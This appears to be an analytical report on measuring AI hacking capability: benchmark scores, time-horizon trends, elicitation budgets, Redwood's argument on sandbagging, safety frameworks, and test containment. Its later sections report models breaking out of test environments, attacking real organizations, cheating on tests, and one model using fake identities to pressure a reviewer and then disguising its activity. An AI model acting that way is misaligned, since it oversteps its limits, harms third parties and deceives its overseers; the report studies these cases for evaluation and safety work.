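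Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges (38%), and Sol solved 34 (15%). Astra had a perfect average on single-skill tasks about finding and exploiting flaws, but when the targets were real products it solved only 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones. That drop is a better guide than any single score to how well test results carry over to real software.

Irregular grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions evidently don't match how hard the challenges are for these models. Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol did about equally well at all three lower levels. Neither model solved any Elite challenges, but the label alone doesn't make that level a fixed barrier.

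Astra scored only one point above Sol at evading detection, though it improved at nearly everything else. Attackers need this skill badly on a monitored network, but an undefended range doesn't require it at all. If the pattern holds, scores on undefended ranges will rise faster than success against companies that watch their networks.

Even tests on real products involve some simplification. Astra found a new memory flaw in a widely used open-source database that could have let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. It also found one in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which isolates web content from the rest of the computer, so the flaw alone wouldn't have fully compromised an ordinary browser.

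Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it saw didn't extend to fully hardened targets. But OpenAI reported that in tests led by security experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer, using flaws it had found itself. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

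Both can be right, because the targets were different and OpenAI's experts may have directed the model toward promising areas, though *Path to Astra* doesn't say how much they helped. If they did, the difference is itself an elicitation gap, which a skilled team can exploit more easily than a beginner can. A state agency has its own experts, so Irregular's result may understate what the agency could get out of the model.

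### What attackers have done so far

In May 2026 Google reported an AI-developed exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers didn't yet know about. So attackers can already use AI for more than help with known flaws. One case doesn't show how often this happens, or how much of the work people did.

State-linked attackers have also used a leading closed model. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* discusses an operation in which people set the objectives and Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work. Anthropic saw thousands of small tasks that looked like ordinary security work, and no single request was obviously an attack. Any safeguard that judges requests one at a time could easily miss such an operation, and OpenAI now tries to follow activity across conversations.

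The NCSC gave the broadest account on 24 November 2026, reporting "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Attackers were pairing agent frameworks designed for authorized security testing with cheap open models or resold access. They reportedly used the most prominent framework, Artex, to compromise the European Commission in October. Martin adds that the FBI has warned of both criminals and state-sponsored groups using it.

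These attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave a typical attacker no ability they couldn't already have had. The tools made attacks faster, more thorough and cheaper. An agent can check everything a company has left exposed, learn from each failure and keep going at little cost. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly forecasts that AI will probably change how fast and how widely attackers work more than it changes their goals.

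Tests like ExploitBench measure a different gain. They show how difficult a flaw a model can exploit, while attackers have mostly benefited from trying easy flaws on many targets. Three weeks earlier, officials had pointed to a surge in the number of flaws that software companies were finding and fixing. But *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are consistent if attackers have so far had little need for new flaws because the old ones still work.

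The NCSC can describe only the attacks that someone noticed. It says the current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so its account probably overrepresents careless attackers with cheap tools. A well-resourced group that quietly used a better model against a few chosen targets would be much less likely to appear in it.

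## Whether published trends understate offensive capability

Governments also plan around how fast AI is getting better at hacking, because new defenses can take longer to put in place than new models take to arrive. If a published trend understates every model's ability, governments have less warning than they expect. If the trend rises too slowly, that shortfall grows every year. Tests with tight budgets clearly cause the first error. Thinner evidence suggests that published trends also rise too slowly.

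### How AISI measures its trend

AISI defines the length of each of its self-contained hacking tasks as the time a security expert would need to complete it. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, which AISI sets at 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI expects it to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble AISI's own.

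To find that length, testers fit an S-shaped curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then read off where it crosses 80%. The model doesn't suddenly start failing at that point. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on software tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only some of the time.

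AISI limits every attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that old and new models are comparable. It then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Leaving out any single model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the newer estimate doesn't depend on one release. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

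Revising the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 months raises the horizon's forecast growth over one year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

### An error in level or an error in slope

If a horizon H doubles every D months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. On a chart with a logarithmic scale, this is a straight line with slope 1/D.

If better elicitation multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor c, the trend line on a log scale moves up but keeps its slope. The published doubling time of D months is then correct, but the published trend is always D × log₂ c months behind. For example, if D is 6 and elicitation quadruples every horizon, the published trend is 12 months behind.

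If newer models gain more from elicitation than older ones, c itself grows. Say it doubles every G months. The true doubling time D* then satisfies

1/D* = 1/D + 1/G

If published capability doubles every 6 months and the ratio between true and published capability doubles every 12, true capability doubles every 4 months. Over two years, the published trend would predict a 16-fold increase, while the actual increase would be 64-fold. A planner could measure a constant ratio once and correct for it, but would have to keep remeasuring a growing one.

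The factor can also shrink over time, which would make the published slope too steep. The gain from extra attempts seems to be shrinking. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models gained less both from splitting a budget and from resubmitting answers on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench. The correlations rest on only six models per benchmark. The likely reason for the decline is that newer models solve more tasks on the first try, which leaves fewer for the second. The gain from custom scaffolds may also shrink if newer models depend on them less.

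Testing with few tokens, few attempts and a plain scaffold could therefore introduce errors in the trend's slope that partly cancel out. Token budgets matter most for the argument that published trends are too shallow, because AISI has measured their effect on hacking tasks.

### AISI's re-analysis at 50 million tokens

In June 2026, AISI estimated time horizons again at different budgets.

| | Horizon at 2.5 million tokens | Horizon at 50 million tokens | Increase |
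|---|---|---|---|
| One recent leading model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours | 6-fold |
| The frontier in June 2026 | about 2 hours | about 14 hours | 7-fold |

A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. If the capped trend continued at that pace, a test at 2.5 million tokens would first show a 14-hour horizon about 13 months after a test at 50 million tokens did. AISI's long runs cost about $10 each on average, so an attacker could buy that head start cheaply.

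The 13-month figure is only an illustration. The calculation assumes that both horizons are accurate and that the 4.7-month doubling continues, although the newest models had already departed from that trend. AISI's range of doubling times, 4.1 to 5.0 months, gives 11.5 to 14 months, and the older 8-month estimate gives 22 months. The calculation also describes attacks on targets that allow a long attempt, like the isolated puzzles in AISI's collection.

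AISI also found that the trend for models released over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. This makes the doubling time 1.6 times shorter, so a doubling time of 4 months at the lower budget would be 2.5 months at the higher one. The 4.7-month doubling time can't simply be divided by 1.6, because it is based on models going back to late 2024, while the 60% figure covers only the past year's models.

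The two models in the table would by themselves make the line only slightly steeper. The larger budget added 3 hours 20 minutes to the weaker model's horizon and 12 hours to the frontier model's, but the slope depends on the ratio, and the gains were similar at sixfold and sevenfold. Most of the extra steepness must come from models that gained much less than sixfold. If the capped horizon doubled every 4.7 months, the gain from the larger budget would have to grow almost threefold in a year to make the line 60% steeper. Models from a year earlier would then have gained only about 2.4-fold. That is plausible, because AISI had found that older models often lost track of long attempts, but the slope of the 50-million-token line depends heavily on how well AISI measured those older models.

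The gains also show that tokens weren't the only limit. AISI's rule relating human time to tokens implies that a budget 20 times larger should be enough for tasks at least 20 times longer. That would have given the model in the first row a horizon of more than 13 hours. It reached only 4 hours, so it was probably failing many of the longer tasks for reasons that more tokens didn't fix.

### Estimates from outside AISI

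Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, used METR's method to estimate hacking horizons on five benchmarks and found that they were doubling about every 5 months. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of 6 minutes. Peters called the work a rough research note and, in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), listed its weaknesses, including that models got only one attempt at each task.

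Lyptus Research, an AI safety organization, published a larger study in spring 2026. It covered 291 tasks from seven benchmarks, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the human times. Its main results, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*, were that horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of a little over 3 hours, above both trends. The leading models in AISI's data soon afterwards were also above both trends.

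Lyptus gave its models 2 million tokens, close to AISI's limit. When it gave GPT-5.3 Codex 10 million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. This shows that the lower limit understated the model's capability. The researchers also took it as a sign that they were still underestimating the rate of progress, but to establish that, they would need to know how much older models gain from the same increase.

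The 10.5-hour estimate may also be too high. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, notes that Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. If the reruns started from scratch, the model got a second chance on those tasks as well as a bigger budget. A task that it solves half the time at either budget would count as solved 75% of the time. The estimate also extends the fitted curve beyond the data, since the longest tasks in the study take people less than 7 hours.

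METR's software trend is the usual comparison. AISI calculates that METR's 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Mythos Preview is included. This is close to AISI's own figure of 4.7 months, although METR sets a looser token limit and checks whether each model had enough tokens. But the doubling time depends on many choices, as the range of published estimates shows.

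| Estimate | Tasks | Models since | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | Hacking | about 2020 | 50% | about 5 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, spring 2026 | Hacking | 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, spring 2026 | Hacking | 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | 2019 | 50% | 6.5 months |
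| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | 2023 | 50% | 4.3 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | 2024 | 50% | 2.9 months |

The three METR rows come from one data set, and the doubling time falls by more than half when the starting date moves from 2019 to 2024. Choosing 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon several times shorter but affects the doubling time less, since METR finds that the two trends are very similar.

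The choice of tasks also affects the slope. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR also switched testing software, but found that this had little effect. Without any change in the models, the revision moved the slope about half as much as AISI's twentyfold increase in its token limit did.

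Software trends have recently exceeded forecasts, even without any correction for elicitation. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* used METR's data to predict that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours in February, and METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview, released in April, was about 17 hours.

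### Too few long tasks

The 14-hour horizon in AISI's re-analysis is an extrapolation, like the Lyptus result, because the longest task in the collection takes people 12 hours. AISI's fit includes a penalty, a standard way to keep a curve from becoming too extreme when a model fails almost no tasks, and the size of that penalty can affect the result.

AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt even at 2.5 million tokens, which makes the 2-hour horizon estimated for the frontier at that limit look surprisingly low. A model can have a horizon shorter than the longest tasks it solves if it fails enough shorter ones, because the horizon comes from one curve fitted to all its results. The estimate might also describe the trend line rather than the best model. If the horizon at that limit was longer than 2 hours, the gap between the horizons at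 the two token budgets was smaller than sevenfold.

If estimates of how long tasks take people are wrong by different amounts for short and long tasks, the slope of the trend is wrong too. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires have less background knowledge than someone doing the work in their job. If every time is too long by the same factor, only the level of the trend is wrong. But the error could be different for long tasks, where there are few timings to check against. AISI has timed few people on its six longest tasks, and METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If AISI's longest tasks take half as long as it thinks, the horizons of the newest models would fall by up to half, while those of older models would stay the same. With a full halving, a year of growth at 4.7 months per doubling would fall from about 2.6 doublings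 to 1.6, and the doubling time would rise to almost 8 months.

Cheating can make the newest models look better than they are. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI examined took shortcuts or prohibited actions in hacking tests. METR had so much trouble with cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that it declined to endorse any time horizon for the model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, so this scoring decision changes the result more than AISI's twentyfold increase in tokens did.

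Saturation has the opposite effect, because a model that nearly completes a test has little room to improve its score. In a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in July 2026, the leading American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). The strongest finished the attack six or seven times in ten. A model twice as capable could raise that average by at most 3.5 steps.

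Testers have since moved to harder targets. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both Irregular's FrontierCyber test and the Zero Energy range. These results show that hacking ability kept rising quickly after June, but they can't extend AISI's curve because they are success rates on different tests rather than horizons on the same tasks.

### The same name on two different models

A trend chart usually gives each model one point, but developers often keep training a model after testers have evaluated one saved version, or checkpoint. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished the simulation The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners.

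Ten attempts each are too few to show that the newer version was twice as reliable. If both versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by luck about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it, which makes a real improvement more likely.

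AISI concluded that a later version of the same model can meaningfully change its estimate of what leading models can do. Pre-release scores can therefore be out of date by the time people use a model, an error unrelated to prompts, tools or budgets. Comparing testers' results also becomes harder, because the same name on two charts can refer to models of different ability. For example, METR's horizon for Mythos Preview belongs to an early version, while McFadyen and colleagues analyzed the newer one.

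A steady delay between testing and release would lower a trend line without changing its slope. The slope would be too shallow if developers were making larger improvements after testing than they used to, but two checkpoints of one model can't show whether they are.

### The argument for keeping a modest budget

Some of this criticism overlooks that a test with a modest protocol is meant to measure change, so the protocol has to stay the same. If AISI had raised its limit with every new generation of models, horizons would have risen even if the models had not improved, and nobody could have separated progress in models from growth in budgets. Better prompts and scaffolds would cause the same problem if testers put more work into the newest models than into older ones.

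Testers also can't always apply a new protocol to old models, so keeping the old protocol is sometimes the only way to have a long trend. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for its revised suite, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

A modest token budget can also be enough for relative comparisons. AISI measured how far open models trailed closed ones on 70 tasks at 2.5 million tokens, to keep the results comparable with its earlier ones. When it repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks at 50 million tokens, 20 times the budget, each open model still matched the same closed model, so the lag was unchanged.

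That check compared models of similar ability released a few months apart, which probably use long attempts about equally well. A trend covers models of very different ability, and a fixed token limit affects them differently. An older model that fails a 10-hour task probably couldn't have done it anyway, so the limit doesn't lower its score. A newer model may fail the same task only because it ran out of tokens. As models improve, the limit causes more of their failures, so scores measured under the same protocol understate their ability by a growing amount.

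To keep the comparison without the error, McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing every generation at matched budgets over the same large range. Testers can then continue the 2.5-million-token trend and draw a 50-million-token trend from the same long runs. This is expensive, and it is too late to do it for models that have already been withdrawn. Still, two trends are much more useful than one, because the distance between them shows the error in the level and any difference in steepness shows the error in the slope.

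Trends measured at a constant number of tokens also leave out falling prices, which let an attacker buy longer attempts for the same money. The attacker's best result can therefore rise even when the model stays the same. If a 20-fold increase in budget extends the horizon sevenfold, a tenfold fall in token prices would extend it about 4.5-fold at constant spending, in addition to any gains from new models. Prices don't always fall, however. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as its Opus models, and in tests by the security company XBOW, giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time often produced equal or better results than Mythos Preview for less money.

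## How evaluators try to estimate an attacker's best result

Running every model with a large token budget corrects the trend in scores for limits on tokens, but testers also want to account for methods they haven't tried. A score is at best a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. To call a model safe, testers need an upper bound, which requires a further assumption about attackers or about tasks they didn't run.

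### Matching a named attacker

The most direct method is to choose an attacker and give the testers at least as much expertise and computing power. If the testers fail, the attacker will probably fail with the same model too. The AI Security Institute uses a checklist to make such experiments more reliable. Its researchers set a proper baseline, run a small pilot, keep answers from leaking between tasks, and record what worked and what didn't.

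Matching works best for attackers whose resources testers can estimate. It works badly for a state agency, which keeps its methods secret.

Matching the number of attempts also proves surprisingly little. Suppose an attacker will make k independent attempts on a target, each with the same chance of success. Testers make k attempts on that target and all of them fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, this rules out only success rates so high that k failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The attacker's chance of at least one success could still be as high as 95%. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below 10%, testers need n failures in a row, where

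n = k × ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 ≈ 28k

Testers need about 570 failed attempts to rule out success by an attacker who makes 20 attempts. At AISI's average of $10 per long attempt, the testing would cost about $5,700, compared with $200 for the attack.

### Raising the budget until the score stops rising

Instead of choosing a particular attacker to model, testers can add attempts and tokens until the score levels off, as the Princeton-led team recommended. Levelling off shows that more attempts and tokens won't help, but a different scaffold may still do better, as the self-revising agents did.

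Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind admit that elicitation has no clear stopping point. A team that has tried ten prompts can always try an eleventh, and a series of failures may only mean that the team has run out of good ideas. In practice, teams usually stop when they run out of time or money.

AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable. This saves money, but a stable score isn't always the highest a model can reach, because some models solve tasks very late in a run.

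Publishing a capability curve instead of a single score lets readers choose which attacker budget to consider. Someone worried about a criminal with $10 and someone worried about an agency with $10,000 can look at different points on the same curve. But the curve applies to only one scaffold and stops at the most the testers spent.

### Minimum informative budgets

A minimum informative budget is the smallest budget at which a failure is evidence about the model. Testers can set it from the known success that used the fewest tokens. For The Last Ones, the minimum is at least 30 million tokens. If nobody has solved the task, testers have to estimate the minimum from how long a person would need, which is much less precise.

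Evaluators also need to set a minimum number of attempts. At 95% confidence, five failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%. Ruling out a rate above 5% at the same confidence level takes 59 failures in a row, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299.

### Safety margins and forecasts

Testers can also compensate for underestimating a model by setting a lower warning threshold. Suppose a government decides that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete attack tasks that take an expert 40 hours. AISI's larger token budget raised the leading models' time horizon about sevenfold, so the threshold for a test at the smaller budget should be just under 6 hours. If a better scaffold could double the horizon again, the threshold should be just under 3 hours.

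The margin is hard to set because its size depends on the gap, which testers can't measure. Past gaps are a guide, but AISI found that newer models gained more from extra tokens, so a margin that was generous last year may be too small now. Too large a margin is also a problem, because it restricts models too early. At recent rates of progress, a sevenfold margin would lead to restrictions about a year before models reached the danger level.

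Some evaluators try to estimate the gap directly by forecasting from smaller runs. OpenAI, for example, calculated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve three-quarters of a puzzle set. Testers can check such a forecast by hiding some of their data. They could use the first 10 million tokens of each run to predict the score at 50 million, then compare the prediction with the real score. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only between those two budgets, so a method that missed them would fail the check.

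The AI Security Institute also sees elicitation as a way to predict what future models can do using few resources. Both kinds of forecast are least reliable when the task changes. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that results on a set of tasks support statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set, but it is unclear how well they apply in other contexts.

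### Competitions and bounties

Open competitions like Palisade's bring in ideas a single team wouldn't have had. AISI offered a bounty in November 2024 for new tests and agent scaffolds.

The best entry is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Criminals have no reason to enter, and companies that sell hacking agents may prefer to keep their best methods private. Entrants also usually work with the public version of a model, so a leading model's refusals can ruin the result. An organizer could give them a version without safeguards, but would then have to trust dozens of teams to contain it.

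### Redwood's argument, premise by premise

Whichever method testers choose, they need an argument that connects their result to the worst that could happen. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, examines this argument. It treats a capability evaluation as a way to set an upper limit on the harm a model will cause in a particular deployment. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a test task that resembles it, elicits the model's best performance on that task and extrapolates from that performance to the harm.

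Redwood distinguishes two uses of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most a person could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning a model. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates the most a model might do if something it encounters after release triggers dangerous behavior that it never showed in tests. In both, the developer uses a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the person or model it doesn't trust.

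For human misuse, the argument has three premises.

1. **The testers are at least as capable as the attackers.** Redwood's example is a red team (testers who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors. They would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists likely to try, and each would probably be more skilled.
2. **The situation doesn't change.** It does, because outsiders keep inventing better scaffolds and training methods, and no red team can stand in for the whole research community. Redwood's answer is to repeat the test regularly. The red team can read the same published research as a lone attacker, so it should keep up.
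3. **The developer can respond to a bad result.** It can restrict a model that runs only on its own servers, but not one whose weights are public or stolen.

This argument is good when the attacker is a lone criminal using a hosted model, but much weaker when the attacker is a state agency, which may have more staff than the red team and better methods that it never publishes.

It is harder to bound how much the model's own behavior lowers its score. Evaluators can prompt a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. The developer lists ways this version might still underperform, such as sandbagging, a lingering aversion to harm, or a habit of imitating how a person would do the task, and argues that helpful-only training removes most of them. That is plausible for an aversion to harm, which would also show up in training if the training included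 some dangerous tasks. It is less plausible for sandbagging, because a model could hold back only on the few tests that matter most.

The developer therefore has to argue that such targeted sandbagging is unlikely. Redwood suggests checking whether the model can think of sandbagging strategies, whether its scores dip below the trend, and whether it fails easy tasks while passing hard ones. A model that underperforms on a few tasks may produce an odd pattern of scores, and if it underperforms on many, engineers will try to train the weakness away. But evaluators won't notice an odd score if they don't know what score to expect.

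The other route is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself, which requires three further premises:

1. **A model that holds back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks.** Suppose a developer has ten tasks, trains on five chosen at random and tests on the rest. If the model sandbags on only one task, there is an even chance that the task is in the test set, where training never touched it. Models may also recognize text that they didn't write, and so imitate human examples in training but behave differently when they write for themselves.
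2. **Training penalizes holding back.** This fails if human graders can't recognize the model's best work or human experts can't demonstrate it. Models may also do better with strategies that no person would use.
3. **The penalty removes the behavior.** "Do not sandbag" is a simple lesson, so a few examples might be enough. But in reinforcement learning a model could avoid ever trying the strategies that training would reward. Redwood thinks people can often counter this by telling the model which strategy to try.

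Hacking tests largely satisfy the second premise because an automatic check can detect success, however strange the method. They satisfy the first less fully because the tasks that matter most are few and expensive to build.

Redwood recommends testing the whole procedure on models deliberately trained to hide an ability, like the password-locked models. Such tests can be convincing if they cover several ways of underperforming. They have the same limitation as the auditing contest, since researchers built the models to underperform. They also can't check for abilities that the researchers have no way of bringing out. Redwood doesn't expect companies to handle all of this soon, and accepts simplifications as long as they are clear and well reasoned.

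### What rules and company policies require

Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to several of these methods. They agree that their elicitation will match the abilities of relevant attackers and be at least state of the art. They can do this by adjusting computing budgets, scaffolds and tools, or by fine-tuning, and they should reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. They must leave a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The Code sets no minimum number of tokens or attempts.

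The three leading American developers made similar commitments in their 2025 frameworks for handling severe risks. OpenAI aimed to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could extract, using its best scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Anthropic assumed that someone might steal the weights, so its testers used models without safeguards and considered what fine-tuning and expert prompting could add. Google DeepMind sought to give models suitable scaffolding and set alert thresholds meant to trigger before a model became dangerous.

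*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) graded the frameworks of 12 developers in December 2025. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, but some developers scored much higher on elicitation.

| What the framework should cover | Highest scores | Lowest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches realistic attackers | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft 75% | Five developers at 0% |
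| How often to test | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Improvements from later scaffolds and fine-tuning | Anthropic and Microsoft 50% | Seven at 10% or below |
| Outside changes, such as cheaper elicitation | Google DeepMind 50%, Meta 25% | Ten at 10% or below |

Stelling and colleagues graded whether commitments exist in writing, not how good they are or whether companies keep them. OpenAI's 90% therefore doesn't mean its tests find 90% of what an attacker could. The low scores in the last two rows are more worrying, because the gap can widen after a test even if the model stays the same. Microsoft at least commits to retesting every six months to account for better tools and fine-tuning.

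Eight of the 12 developers also scored 10% or less on quantifying their danger thresholds. Without a number, nobody can calculate a safety margin. OpenAI's top hacking level, for instance, depends on phrases such as "many hardened real-world critical systems". When OpenAI decided in September 2026 that Astra had reached this level, it combined benchmark scores with expert assessments. That is sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell how close an earlier model had come.

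Enforcement is also uncertain. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise to elicit "realistically". Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which at least gives outsiders a regular chance to see what it tested.

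### When test agents attacked real targets

In the summer of 2026, some models attacked real systems after testers removed their safeguards and gave them realistic tools to make them as capable as possible. None of these policies had solved this problem with good elicitation.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of a sealed test environment and reach Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during tests. An outside tester had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation.

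The search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that also involved internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the missed transcripts contained a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the UK institute had deliberately connected its agents to the internet to give them what a capable human attacker would have, including the ability to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs on two cyber ranges, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

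Some of the tasks were misconfigured, so the agent wrongly believed that it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behavior, since the agent did the same in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. When someone challenged its code in public, the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Redwood had argued that targeted sandbagging was unlikely partly because the models of the time could barely manage deceptive reasoning. The AISI incident weakens that premise because it shows a model planning and sustaining a deception, though it isn't a case of sandbagging.

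### How testers responded

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By October 1 it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring, and reviewed how it designs tests, and it was able to resume most of its work (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI reports that Irregular also paused its tests after one of OpenAI's models, through a similar mistake, attacked a real website that it seems to have taken for part of the simulation.

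Anthropic also stopped hacking tests and then restarted them with new rules for outside testers, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Tests now run by default in a sealed environment without internet access. Anthropic will consider exceptions for its unreleased models only if it and the testers can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of bounds. Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model what it may and may not do, and monitor it in real time.

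The problem also occurred outside hacking tests. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gave examples of Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its security and monitoring.

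These incidents had different causes, and people disagree about how much realism testers should give up. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", despite the missing monitoring. If they are right, testers could eventually restore internet access behind better monitoring. In November 2026, Australia published similar guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, which tells testers to limit agents' permissions, rehearse emergency shutdowns and avoid relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

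### Whether containment widens the gap

Attackers don't contain their agents the way evaluators do, so containment probably widens the gap for some kinds of attack. An agent without internet access can't look up a recent flaw, download a missing tool or deceive a real person. It also has to obey instructions about what is off-limits, and an attacker would leave those instructions out. A monitor that stops too many harmless runs will lower scores further.

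Cutting off internet access may lower scores only slightly on many tests, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Browsing rarely helped gpt-oss with its puzzles, and the Astra models solved Zero Energy without internet access. Sealing a test can also make a score more accurate, because the agent can no longer find the answers online. The loss is likely to be greatest in attacks that depend on outside tools or on people. Testers could measure it by running the same range with and without a monitored internet connection.

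The new rules also change the test protocol, so testers will need to run some older models under them to keep trends comparable.

Pauses and disputes can matter more than any single restriction, because evaluators underestimate a model more when they can't test it at all than when they run a sealed test. In September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test the companies' new models, though OpenAI later let AISI test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra.

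### What could replace the lost realism

Testers can easily restore some of what a sealed test loses. They can store copies of common security tools and technical documents inside the environment, or allow connections only to approved sites. AISI is building this kind of fine-grained control into its ranges. Testers can also install real products, like those in Irregular's FrontierCyber test, on isolated machines, which makes the target realistic without connecting it to anyone else's network.

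People are harder to replace in a test. Another AI model can play a website, a colleague or a whole network. Anthropic has used such simulations to study misbehavior, with a second model inventing the result of every command. But a simulated employee may be easier or harder to fool than a real one, and evaluators can't tell which without comparing it to real people.

Simulations can also give conflicting results. Astra never went after the decoy targets in OpenAI's simulated test, but in AISI's simulations it carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both results may be correct because the tests measured different kinds of misbehavior, but either one alone would be misleading.

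A model may also realize that it is in a simulation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they noticed the test. Noticing matters less for tests of skill than for tests of what a model chooses to do, unless the model deliberately underperforms.

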